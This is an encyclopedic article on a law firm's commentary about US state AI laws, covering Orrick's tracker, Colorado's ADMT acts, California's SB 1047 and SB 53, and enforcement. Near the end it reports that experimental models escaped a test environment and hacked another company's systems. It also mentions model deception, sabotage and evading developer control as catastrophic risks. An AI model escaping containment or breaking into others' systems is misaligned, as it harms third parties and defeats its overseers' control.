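# Shannon Yavorsky's legal commentary on US state AI laws and compliance

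## Yavorsky's work at Orrick and the firm's state AI law tracker

Shannon Yavorsky is a privacy and technology lawyer at Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe, an American law firm with an international practice. She co-leads its artificial intelligence (AI) practice and its global Cyber, Privacy & Data Innovation group, and works from San Francisco and London. Orrick publishes a good deal of commentary on US state AI laws, including client alerts (short articles that explain a legal change to clients and prospective clients), a monthly newsletter, and the U.S. AI Law Tracker, an online table of enacted state laws. Some of it is published under Yavorsky's name, often with colleagues, and some under the firm's name alone.

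Yavorsky came to AI through privacy. Samantha Stokes reported Yavorsky's move to Orrick from Venable, another US firm, in The Recorder, a California legal newspaper, on March 2, 2020. Yavorsky had also practiced at Kirkland & Ellis and Squire Patton Boggs. Stokes listed licenses in California, England and Wales, and Ireland. *Shannon Yavorsky*, Orrick's current biography, mentions California and England and Wales.

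The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organizations handle personal data, had applied since 2018 and covered many American companies. California's Consumer Privacy Act had taken effect two months before Yavorsky's move. She told Stokes that being an English and Irish lawyer in California helped with both laws, and that more states were considering laws similar to the GDPR. She thought companies needed privacy programs that could scale, to limit their risk as new laws arrived. Her AI work is similar. Orrick says she builds AI governance programs for clients that include a medical device maker. These programs consist of a company's policies, records, reviews and assigned responsibilities for building, buying and using AI.

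The move from privacy law to AI law was a short step because state privacy statutes already covered automated decisions. Virginia's, in force since January 1, 2023, lets people opt out of automated profiling used in decisions about loans, housing, insurance, jobs or health care. An October 26, 2026 copy of Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* has 24 rows labeled "Automated Decision-Making", and 22 of those are based on a consumer privacy law. These systems are often called automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which means technology that processes personal data to make, replace or influence decisions about people. The exact definition differs by state.

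Yavorsky's publications also cover both privacy and AI. JD Supra, a website that republishes law firms' articles, credits her with 2025 pieces on California privacy penalties against two retailers, facial recognition in stadiums, genetic data, Italy's AI law, Colorado's AI act and California's SB 53.

### Why the states write most US AI law

Congress had passed no general AI statute by mid-2026, but states were passing their own AI laws. In a set of presentation slides titled *Making Order Out of the Chaos*, Orrick's Jeremy Kudon (2024) counted 67 AI bills introduced in 2022, 190 in 2023 and 725 in 2024, and only one comprehensive AI law passed in those three years. He compared this with privacy law, where California's act was the only one for years before seven states passed laws in each of two successive sessions. Scott Babwah Brennen (2026), director of the Center on Technology Policy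 at New York University, used a wider definition in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* and counted 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and 109 more by July 1, 2026.

Federal politicians have tried to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law. Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate rejected it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Brennen found fewer states legislating afterwards, 29 by July 1, 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier, though the number of laws fell only slightly. States were especially active on child safety, which the order had said to leave to them. Brennen is cautious about attributing this to the order, since child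 safety would probably have drawn attention anyway.

Many of the laws that matter to business assign duties by role. A developer is a person or company that builds or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses it. A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things like work, credit, housing or health care. With a résumé-screening tool, for example, the software company that builds it is the developer, the employer that runs applicants through it is the deployer, and rejecting an applicant is a consequential decision. According to Orrick's summary of Connecticut's SB 5, the developer of such a tool must give the employer the information it needs to comply, and the employer must make disclosures to applicants. The developer can also agree by contract to take over the employer's duties.

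### How the tracker works

The tracker covers only enacted laws. Its table has seven columns: state, AI scope, name of the law, link to the text, effective date, key requirements, and enforcement and penalties. Users can filter by AI scope, which is a subject label such as deepfakes, employment or health care. Orrick updates the table monthly.

The newsletter reports changes and is called AI Law Center, like the website that houses the tracker. A typical issue answers three questions, lists new or amended state laws by scope, and highlights a few pending bills. In April 2026, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) listed laws from 13 states, including an Idaho law on AI in schools and a Maryland law on grocery pricing. It also flagged the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would keep people under 18 from using AI companions.

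Orrick's total has risen quickly. *AI Law Center* (2025) gave it as more than 150 laws in July 2025. Orrick used a figure of more than 160 in December, and the January 2026 issue of *AI Law Center* (2026) repeated it. By the end of April, Orrick was advertising more than 200. The October 2026 copy has 278 rows covering every state except Alaska and Ohio, with 38 for California, 19 for Utah and 16 for New York.

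Orrick gives a statute a separate row for each subject it covers, so the number of rows is not the number of laws. Connecticut's SB 5 has nine rows and Utah's HB 276 has four. The table also includes a New York City ordinance, several sets of agency rules and two California election laws that a federal court has blocked in whole or in part. Some entries predate the current wave of AI, such as a Missouri child pornography statute from 2006. About a quarter of all rows concern sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. Four rows deal with the most powerful general-purpose models, and only one, for a Texas law, is labeled "Comprehensive AI".

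These totals are hard to reconcile with other people's. Brennen's 159 laws all date from 2025, while Orrick's "160+" at the end of that year was a running total going back two decades. Orrick describes its table as a summary of "key AI laws that may impact your business", so the firm selects which laws to include. The rise from 150 to 278 is good evidence that states are actively legislating on AI, but it is a poor measure of how fast any one company's duties are growing.

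### One entry, before and after an amendment

The row on California's companion chatbot law is an example of what Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* contains. A companion chatbot is a program that simulates a relationship with its user. The table below compares the row in the January 13, 2026 edition with the October version, which includes a later amendment, SB 1119. The table splits Orrick's single "key requirements" column into three lines.

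| Part of the entry | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scope | User-Facing AI | User-Facing AI |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
| Duties toward users generally | Notice that the chatbot is not human, where a reasonable person could think otherwise; a published protocol on suicide and self-harm, with referrals to crisis services | Same |
| Duties concerning minors | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; a break reminder at least every three hours; measures against sexually explicit content; a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | A documented risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks; an independent child safety audit, with a summary to the attorney general within 30 days and a public one within 90; the same warning |
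| Reporting | Annual report | Annual report |
| Enforcement | Private lawsuits for an injunction, attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Same |

The row is useful to a compliance officer because it lists who has to act (the operator of the chatbot platform), what the operator must build, and who can sue. But it is wrong, or at least misleading, about an important date. Anyone reading the October row alone would conclude that child safety audits had been compulsory since January 1, 2026, but a separate row for SB 1119, under the name Adam's Law, gives the date as July 1, 2027. The separate row also lists penalties that are missing from the main row: up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, plus lawsuits by children who suffer actual harm. Orrick's editors probably added the amendment to the old row without changing the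 date.

The break reminders appear in the January row but not the October one, and the table doesn't show whether SB 1119 repealed them, SB 1119 moved them, or the summary omitted them for space. The table also doesn't explain what counts as one violation. At $1,000 per violation, an operator might owe that sum for a missing notice once per user or once per conversation, and the difference could be ruinous. The entry is the firm's text, and Yavorsky's 2025 listing at JD Supra has no separate alert on the chatbot law.

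### What a summary table leaves out

The tracker's most basic omission is whether a law applies to a given company. The privacy rows describe the right to opt out of automated profiling but generally omit the size thresholds and exemptions that determine which businesses must honor it. Many include a note that other obligations may apply depending on the type of data.

"Enacted" also covers laws at very different stages. About forty of the October rows had start dates in the future, the latest being 2029 for California's register of AI auditors. Illinois's ban on discriminatory use of AI in employment took effect on January 1, 2026, along with a duty to notify employees, but Orrick still lists the rules on when and how to give notice as forthcoming.

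The tracker also contains simple mistakes. According to the October row for AB 1159, a California law on student data, school technology companies must use students' information to train AI. That would be an odd requirement in a student privacy law, so the row is most likely missing a "not". The link to the statute is there so that readers can check for such errors.

The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), covers both bills and enacted laws, but only those that govern private organizations across sectors. As of October 6, 2025, it listed seven enacted laws, from California, Colorado, Texas and Utah, when Orrick was already counting more than 150. New York's law on AI companions is in Orrick's table but not among IAPP's seven. IAPP also sorts obligations by developer and deployer, and warns that matching check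 marks do not mean identical duties.

A company that wants to know which broad governance rules are coming would do better with IAPP's list, but one that sells a chatbot or screens job applicants needs Orrick's. Orrick's list is also more current. IAPP's October 2025 page gives January 1, 2026 as the start date for California's AI Transparency Act, while Orrick's January copy gives the amended date, August 2.

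Other law firms run their own trackers. Steptoe (2026) includes pending and vetoed bills, which Orrick covers in its newsletter instead. Epstein Becker Green (2026) limits its table to consumer transparency, health care and employment, and names the three people who compile it.

### Who writes the commentary, and who pays

Authorship is harder to establish for Orrick's publications. JD Supra credits Yavorsky with several of the monthly updates, including one posted on December 3, 2025 whose text matches the November issue of Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025). The JD Supra copy of Orrick's *AI Law Center January 2026 Updates* (2026) lists only the firm as author. A credit is fair evidence that Yavorsky stands behind a piece, but weak evidence that she wrote any particular sentence in it. The unsigned material is best attributed to the firm.

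The firm publishes all this for free because it brings in work. The January update ends with the words "Attorney Advertising" and a warning not to act on it without specific legal advice. Orrick's marketing page, *Global Counsel to AI Companies*, presents the AI Law Center alongside the firm's deals and court cases and lists Yavorsky as one of four key contacts. Orrick says there that it counsels more than 115 companies on AI technology or policy.

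Companies and investment funds also engage Orrick, in its own words, "to advocate for responsible AI legislation", and its public policy group works in all 50 states. In slides from October 2024, Kudon ranked states in three tiers for lobbying, with Colorado in the top tier beside the note "amend". He also asked where the next version of SB 1047, a California bill on powerful AI models that the governor had just vetoed, might appear. The slides list 15 trade associations that could "amplify your voice" and give contact details for legislative leaders in 14 states. Yavorsky's name is not on the slides. Her Orrick biography mentions "regulatory engagement" for one multinational technology client but does not describe her as a lobbyist.

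None of this shows that client interests have distorted an entry in the tracker. A law firm that deliberately gave its clients wrong dates would soon lose those clients, and anyone can check an entry against the statute. Client interests could more easily affect what the firm emphasizes. When Orrick wrote that the new chatbot laws turn "a UX decision into a regulatory and litigation risk", it described them accurately, but from the position of a company that runs a chatbot. A parent whose child uses one would emphasize something else. A firm that sells compliance advice also gains when the law looks complicated, and one that lobbies for its clients may gain when the law looks excessive. The tracker's dates and penalties are therefore a sound starting point for readers who follow the links, but a judgment that a law is too vague or too burdensome deserves a second opinion from someone who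 does not advise the companies it regulates.

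## The Colorado AI Act and rules on automated decisions

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to enact a comprehensive AI statute, the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), but it never took effect. The legislature delayed it in 2025, a federal court paused its enforcement in April 2026, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Yavorsky analyzed the 2024 act in *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a client alert written with three Orrick colleagues, Nick Farnsworth, Matthew Coleman and Peter Graham. Its web address dates from June 2024, but the text is dated September 12, 2025, after the act was first delayed and before it was replaced. Because the four wrote it jointly, none of its views can be credited to Yavorsky alone.

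### What the 2024 act would have required

Most of the act's duties concerned high-risk AI systems. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was "a substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those that affected access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

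The law made exceptions for systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or augment decision-making, but the commentary warned that the definitions could still be read broadly enough to cover a wide range of technologies. The warning was fair, but the commentary didn't explain what makes a factor "substantial", which an employer needs to know if its recruiters glance at a software score before reading an application.

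Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system. Developers also had to give deployers documentation on the system's purpose, foreseeable uses, training data and limitations. This documentation had to explain how the developer had tested for discrimination and reduced the risk, and how to use and monitor the system. Deployers had to run a risk management program and complete impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. Both had to report algorithmic discrimination to the state attorney general without waiting to be asked.

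Consumers would have received notice before a high-risk system made or substantially contributed to a decision about them, with a right to opt out where one was available. After an adverse decision, the deployer would have had to disclose the principal reasons, how far the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The consumer could then have corrected the data, appealed, and asked for human review. Companies would also have had to disclose that any AI system intended to interact with consumers was AI, whether or not it was high-risk.

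### The authors' predictions and the 2026 act

The authors expected much of this to change. By their account, Governor Jared Polis wrote shortly after signing the act that legislators planned to revise it. They drew three likely changes from the letter:

- narrower definitions, so that the act governed only the most high-risk systems;
- no mandatory self-reporting to the attorney general;
- more focus on developers and less on the smaller companies that deploy their systems, which might mean lighter duties or broader exemptions for deployers.

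Polis signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026. It regulates "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

The prediction about self-reporting was correct. Under the new act, the attorney general must instead notify a company if he thinks it can fix a violation, and allow 60 days before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This cure provision expires in 2030. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, so enforcement will probably be selective.

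The definitions are narrower in some ways and broader in others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an alert from another law firm, describes the scope as significantly narrower. The long list of exclusions includes calculators, spam filters, fraud prevention, advertising, and tools that only summarize or organize information for a human reader. Legal services are no longer covered. But an output "materially influences" a decision if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. In ordinary English, "non-de minimis" is a lower bar than "substantial". The act also protects people outside Colorado if a company doing business there evaluates their access to an opportunity in the state.

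A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the act if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids that use. The exclusion may not apply if a recruiter ignores the policy and asks the chatbot to rank résumés, because it depends on what "a person" intends and the recruiter is a person.

The legislature lightened deployers' duties by dropping the requirements for risk programs and impact assessments, but it didn't shift duties to developers as expected. Developers' duties shrank too, mostly to documentation and notices of material updates, while deployers kept nearly all the work of dealing with consumers. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for IAPP, points out that the act applies regardless of an organization's size, so small deployers aren't exempt, and that it also covers nonprofits. Its exemptions are based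 on sector and cover many insurers, FDA-regulated medical devices and, except in hiring, most organizations subject to the federal health privacy law.

The authors didn't predict the largest change, the repeal of the duty of reasonable care itself, though they did say that the final act might deviate further from the version the legislature had passed. Their predictions restated what the governor said he wanted, so the one that clearly came true is better evidence of his influence than of their foresight.

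Dropping impact assessments matters because the remaining notices can't replace them. An impact assessment can compare results across all applicants and show, for example, that a tool rejects older people at twice the rate of younger ones, while a notice covers only one decision about one person. Colorado's laws against discrimination still apply, and the 2026 act divides fault between developer and deployer when someone sues under those laws. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. But a rejected applicant would first have to suspect discrimination, and the new notices give little help in recognizing it.

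### Delays and the xAI lawsuit

The 2024 act was due to take effect in February 2026. Polis called a special session in August 2025 to address the act's costs and implementation. Legislators couldn't agree on new obligations, so they changed only the effective date, to June 30, 2026.

On April 9, 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. It argued that the act would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

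The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side on April 24. Federal civil rights law gives the government the right to intervene in equal protection cases that the US attorney general certifies as being of general public importance. The department argued that deployers required to monitor outcomes for disparities would adjust their systems by race or sex to remove them, so the anti-discrimination law would itself cause discrimination. It presented the intervention as part of a campaign against "woke ideology", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

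With Weiser's agreement, a magistrate judge ordered him on April 27 not to enforce the act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had not yet made that request, and its deadline could be read in two ways. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the replacement act, which gave a deadline of June 11, 2026. Under the docket entry, however, the 28 days start at "final adoption of rulemaking implementing" the 2024 act or any legislation that replaces it, which more naturally means the attorney general's final rules. As of November 16 the docket showed no injunction motion and no request to lift the order, which fits the later deadline.

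If that reading is right, the new act will take effect on January 1, 2027 while its only enforcer is still under an order not to enforce it, and that order isn't limited to violations by xAI. Companies would be unwise to treat the order as an exemption, because the duties still bind them and the court can change it. xAI's case may also be weaker now, because much of its equal protection argument was about the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption, and the 2026 act has neither. But xAI can amend its complaint under the order, and objections to compelled disclosure could survive.

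### The attorney general's rules

The legislature told the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page describes the process, which also covers a new chatbot law. His office took informal comments until July 13 and published draft rules on August 11. It planned to release a revised draft by September 23, but the draft came out on October 6. The public hearing followed on October 26. No final rules had been reported by early December.

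Much of the argument is about the phrase "materially influence". The August draft included a rebuttable presumption that software had influenced a decision when certain conditions were met, including that the final outcome matched the software's output. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, concluded in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the presumption would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. It also warned that an employer unable to explain how its software influenced a decision would fail the disclosure requirement. This would make vendors' documentation important, since many employers don't know how their screening software works.

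Business groups want a narrower test and more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between final rules and compliance. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objected that this statement doesn't bind future enforcement decisions or define those terms. The complaint about time is reasonable, since the final rules may appear only days before companies must follow them. On the consumer side, EPIC, a privacy advocacy organization, testified at the hearing and joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

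### How much human involvement is enough

California's privacy agency has finished its own ADMT rules, and companies must comply from the same day, January 1, 2027. Alabama's privacy law follows on May 1, 2027. The three states differ most in how they treat final decisions that a person makes with a computer's help.

Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules apply only when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every recommendation doesn't count as involved. The rules also apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act: those with about $28 million or more in annual revenue,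 those that process data on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, and those that earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

Alabama has a simpler test. According to the summary in Orrick's tracker, people can opt out of "solely automated" processing that leads to significant decisions on matters such as credit, housing, insurance, employment and health care, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. The summary gives no test for what human involvement takes a decision outside the law. If the statute has none either, a company could argue that even a cursory human check is enough. This opt-out model is common in state privacy laws, including Virginia's.

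Colorado's rules cover technology that only guides or assists a decision, provided that it affects the outcome. A qualified human reviewer can therefore take a tool outside California's rules but not necessarily outside Colorado's, where human review is mainly a remedy for the person the decision went against. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, accurately called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" than California's and asked the attorney general to tighten it. The low threshold has a purpose, because people tend to defer to a software-generated score. Under California's test, an employer can keep the software and train a reviewer, who may still follow its ranking most of the time.

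Colorado's privacy act, which predates the 2026 act, gives consumers a right to opt out of some automated profiling. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the 2026 act doesn't specify how the two laws interact. The privacy act protects people acting in a personal or household capacity, so a job applicant probably can't use that opt-out.

The tracker's California entry omits the human involvement test. It lists a risk assessment, a notice, an opt-out and access to information, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. A reader would conclude that every employer using ADMT in hiring must offer an opt-out. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business can offer a human appeal instead, and it doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess a person's ability to perform the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Both tracker entries are Orrick's text,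 not Yavorsky's.

### Illustration: a rejected job applicant

In this hypothetical case, a company with $50 million in annual revenue advertises the same job in Denver and Los Angeles. Its software scores 300 applications, a recruiter reads the top 30, and the company rejects the rest unread. The software ranks one applicant 240th because it misread the dates of her last job. The table compares the company's duties under each of Colorado's acts, if she applied there, with its duties if she applied in California.

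| Stage | Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | Colorado's 2026 act | California's ADMT rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the software | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination; risk management program; impact assessment; public statement about its high-risk systems | No program or assessment | Risk assessment |
| Notice to applicants | Notice before the decision, with any available right to opt out | Notice that the employer uses covered ADMT and how to learn more; a prominent link near the application is enough | Notice when or before it collects the data, covering how the tool works, the human's role, and rights to access and opt out |
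| After the rejection | Principal reasons, the software's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the software's role, how to request details, and her rights | On request, the tool's purpose, how it processed her data, its output and how the employer used it |
| Correcting data | Opportunity to correct it | On request, instructions for correcting factual errors, but not scores or predictions | A general right under the state's privacy law, not a specific ADMT right |
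| Human review | Appeal, with human review | On request, review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Opt-out or human appeal, unless the hiring exception applies |

Under Colorado's 2026 act, the applicant should learn within a month that software ranked her and that she can ask for details. She can have her employment dates corrected, but the employer doesn't have to correct the score, so she would also need to request human review. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and can't simply default to the ranking. If the employer has already filled the job, it may argue that reconsidering her is not commercially reasonable. The employer must keep records of its compliance for at least three years.

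In California, the employer would owe her an explanation only if she asked for one. The employer may rely on the hiring exception to refuse an appeal, but a tool that misreads employment dates may not work well enough to qualify.

Suppose instead that a trained recruiter reads all 300 applications, considers the rankings, and is free to disagree with them. California's ADMT rules would no longer apply, but Colorado's would if the ranking still affected who got the job. Neither state's rules would apply if the recruiter never saw the rankings and the software didn't filter the applications.

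## California's frontier AI and transparency laws

California regulates companies that use AI to make decisions about people, and through SB 53 it also regulates companies that build the most powerful models. SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Two other laws require generative AI companies to mark their output (SB 942) and describe their training data (AB 2013).

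### SB 1047, the vetoed bill

Orrick's client alert *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* is dated July 19, 2024, about ten weeks before the veto. It lists Yavorsky first among four lawyers to contact with questions, but not as an author.

The July version of the bill applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud computing prices at the start of training. A model made by fine-tuning or further training a covered model also counted if that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

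Before training the model, the developer needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety and security protocol, and had to give the state a copy of the protocol. Before using or releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. Within 30 days of release, it had to certify its compliance to a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. The attorney general or the labor commissioner could seek penalties, damages and, in special cases, an order to shut down or delete a model.

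The bill also regulated computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster with that minimum capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real training runs are slower. The bill required operators to identify their customers, assess whether each one intended to train a covered model, keep access records, and be able to shut down the computers a customer was using.

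Employees of developers, contractors and subcontractors were protected if they reported dangerous AI to the state, and this applied to any AI model, whether or not it was a covered model. Orrick found it unclear whether the protection extended to models that an employer only used.

Legislators softened the bill in August 2024, in part by removing the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and then passed it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk environment.

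### How far SB 1047 would have reached

Orrick wrote that SB 1047 was "unlikely to impact most businesses developing or using AI". That was right about direct duties, since very few companies can spend $100 million on training one model. But the bill would also have affected cloud companies and AI developers' contractors. A small firm that labels data for a large developer, for example, would have had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep records for seven years.

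State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented the cost threshold as protection for startups. Opponents such as Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would hurt startups indirectly by discouraging developers from releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The bill's text partly supported this argument. A developer had to take reasonable safeguards against harm from modified copies of its model and from software that incorporated the model, but developers can't easily control what others do with downloaded copies. It is unknown how many developers would have held back their models. Orrick described the rule on modified copies but didn't discuss its possible effect on model releases.

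The alert also said that no publicly disclosed model had yet passed the compute threshold, which is now out of date. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure, and when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, OpenAI argued that it had complied, not that its models were too small. Any current count of models above the threshold would be an estimate, because developers rarely publish their training compute and Orrick's list of what SB 53's public reports contain doesn't include it.

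### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. JD Supra credits Orrick's alert on the law, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (October 23, 2025), to Yavorsky, perhaps with colleagues.

A frontier model under SB 53 is a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify the redactions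 and keep the full version for five years.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large", and they must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

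- the model evading the control of its developer or user;
- certain cyberattacks or serious crimes by the model;
- expert-level help in creating or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

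Orrick told readers in an alert that violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million. The firm's tracker lists the maximum as $1 million per violation by a large frontier developer and lists no penalty for smaller ones. A small developer that read only the alert would overestimate its exposure.

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. Orrick's account of SB 53 mentions no requirement for a shutdown capability or a certificate of compliance, and no duties for computing clusters. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

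### Will more developers come within scope?

In 2024 Orrick advised businesses to watch for later bills that "may set lower applicability thresholds". In 2025 it warned that SB 53 could eventually cover more developers as computing improved and investment continued. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates to the legislature, but Orrick cautioned that the thresholds might not keep pace.

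The October 2026 edition of Orrick's tracker still lists thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so the legislature hasn't changed either one. SB 53's definition of a frontier model is broader than SB 1047's because it has no minimum training cost and counts operations from later training toward the total. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million would not have been covered by SB 1047, but it is a frontier model under SB 53.

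Suppose a startup with $40 million in revenue downloads a model that another company trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, then trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold. The July version of SB 1047 would not have covered the startup, because the original model wasn't a covered model. Under SB 53, the startup may have become a frontier developer. Orrick's alert doesn't address whether the other company's operations count toward the startup's total, which the startup would need to know before releasing the model.

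Orrick's warning was therefore sound, but the consequences for newcomers are mild. The startup would have to publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It wouldn't need a catastrophic risk framework until its revenue passed $500 million.

Other states have tended to copy California's approach rather than lower its thresholds. The best-known example is New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after legislators agreed to model it on SB 53 and use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewritten act applies from January 1, 2027, and is still stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, a new office in the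 Department of Financial Services oversees them, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Yavorsky's 2025 JD Supra listing has no separate alert on the RAISE Act.

### Enforcement of SB 53

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards against behavior such as deception and sabotage at that risk level, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

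OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests hadn't shown such autonomy but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

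The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, which makes a company's safety promises binding but lets the company write and change them. A vaguely worded framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so careful developers may take on more legal risk than careless ones. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a related point when he told Nolan how low the law's minimum requirements are.

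A more serious test came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, relayed a Politico report that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Orrick summarizes it as requiring death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or "rogue AI materially increasing catastrophic risk". The hack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. One could argue that hundreds of agents breaking into another company's systems met the last criterion, but "materially increasing" is vague enough for a developer to disagree.

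OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The legislature doesn't seem to have acted on the request. Newsom's deadline for signing the year's bills passed on September 30, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), and Orrick's October entry for SB 53 shows no amendment.

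In September, Newsom also signed SB 813, which lets California designate independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. According to Orrick's summaries, neither law requires frontier developers to hire these assessors or auditors. The same month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

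### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. In *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, Lansing (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the case as enforcing "California's consumer protection laws" and seeking to end a public nuisance.

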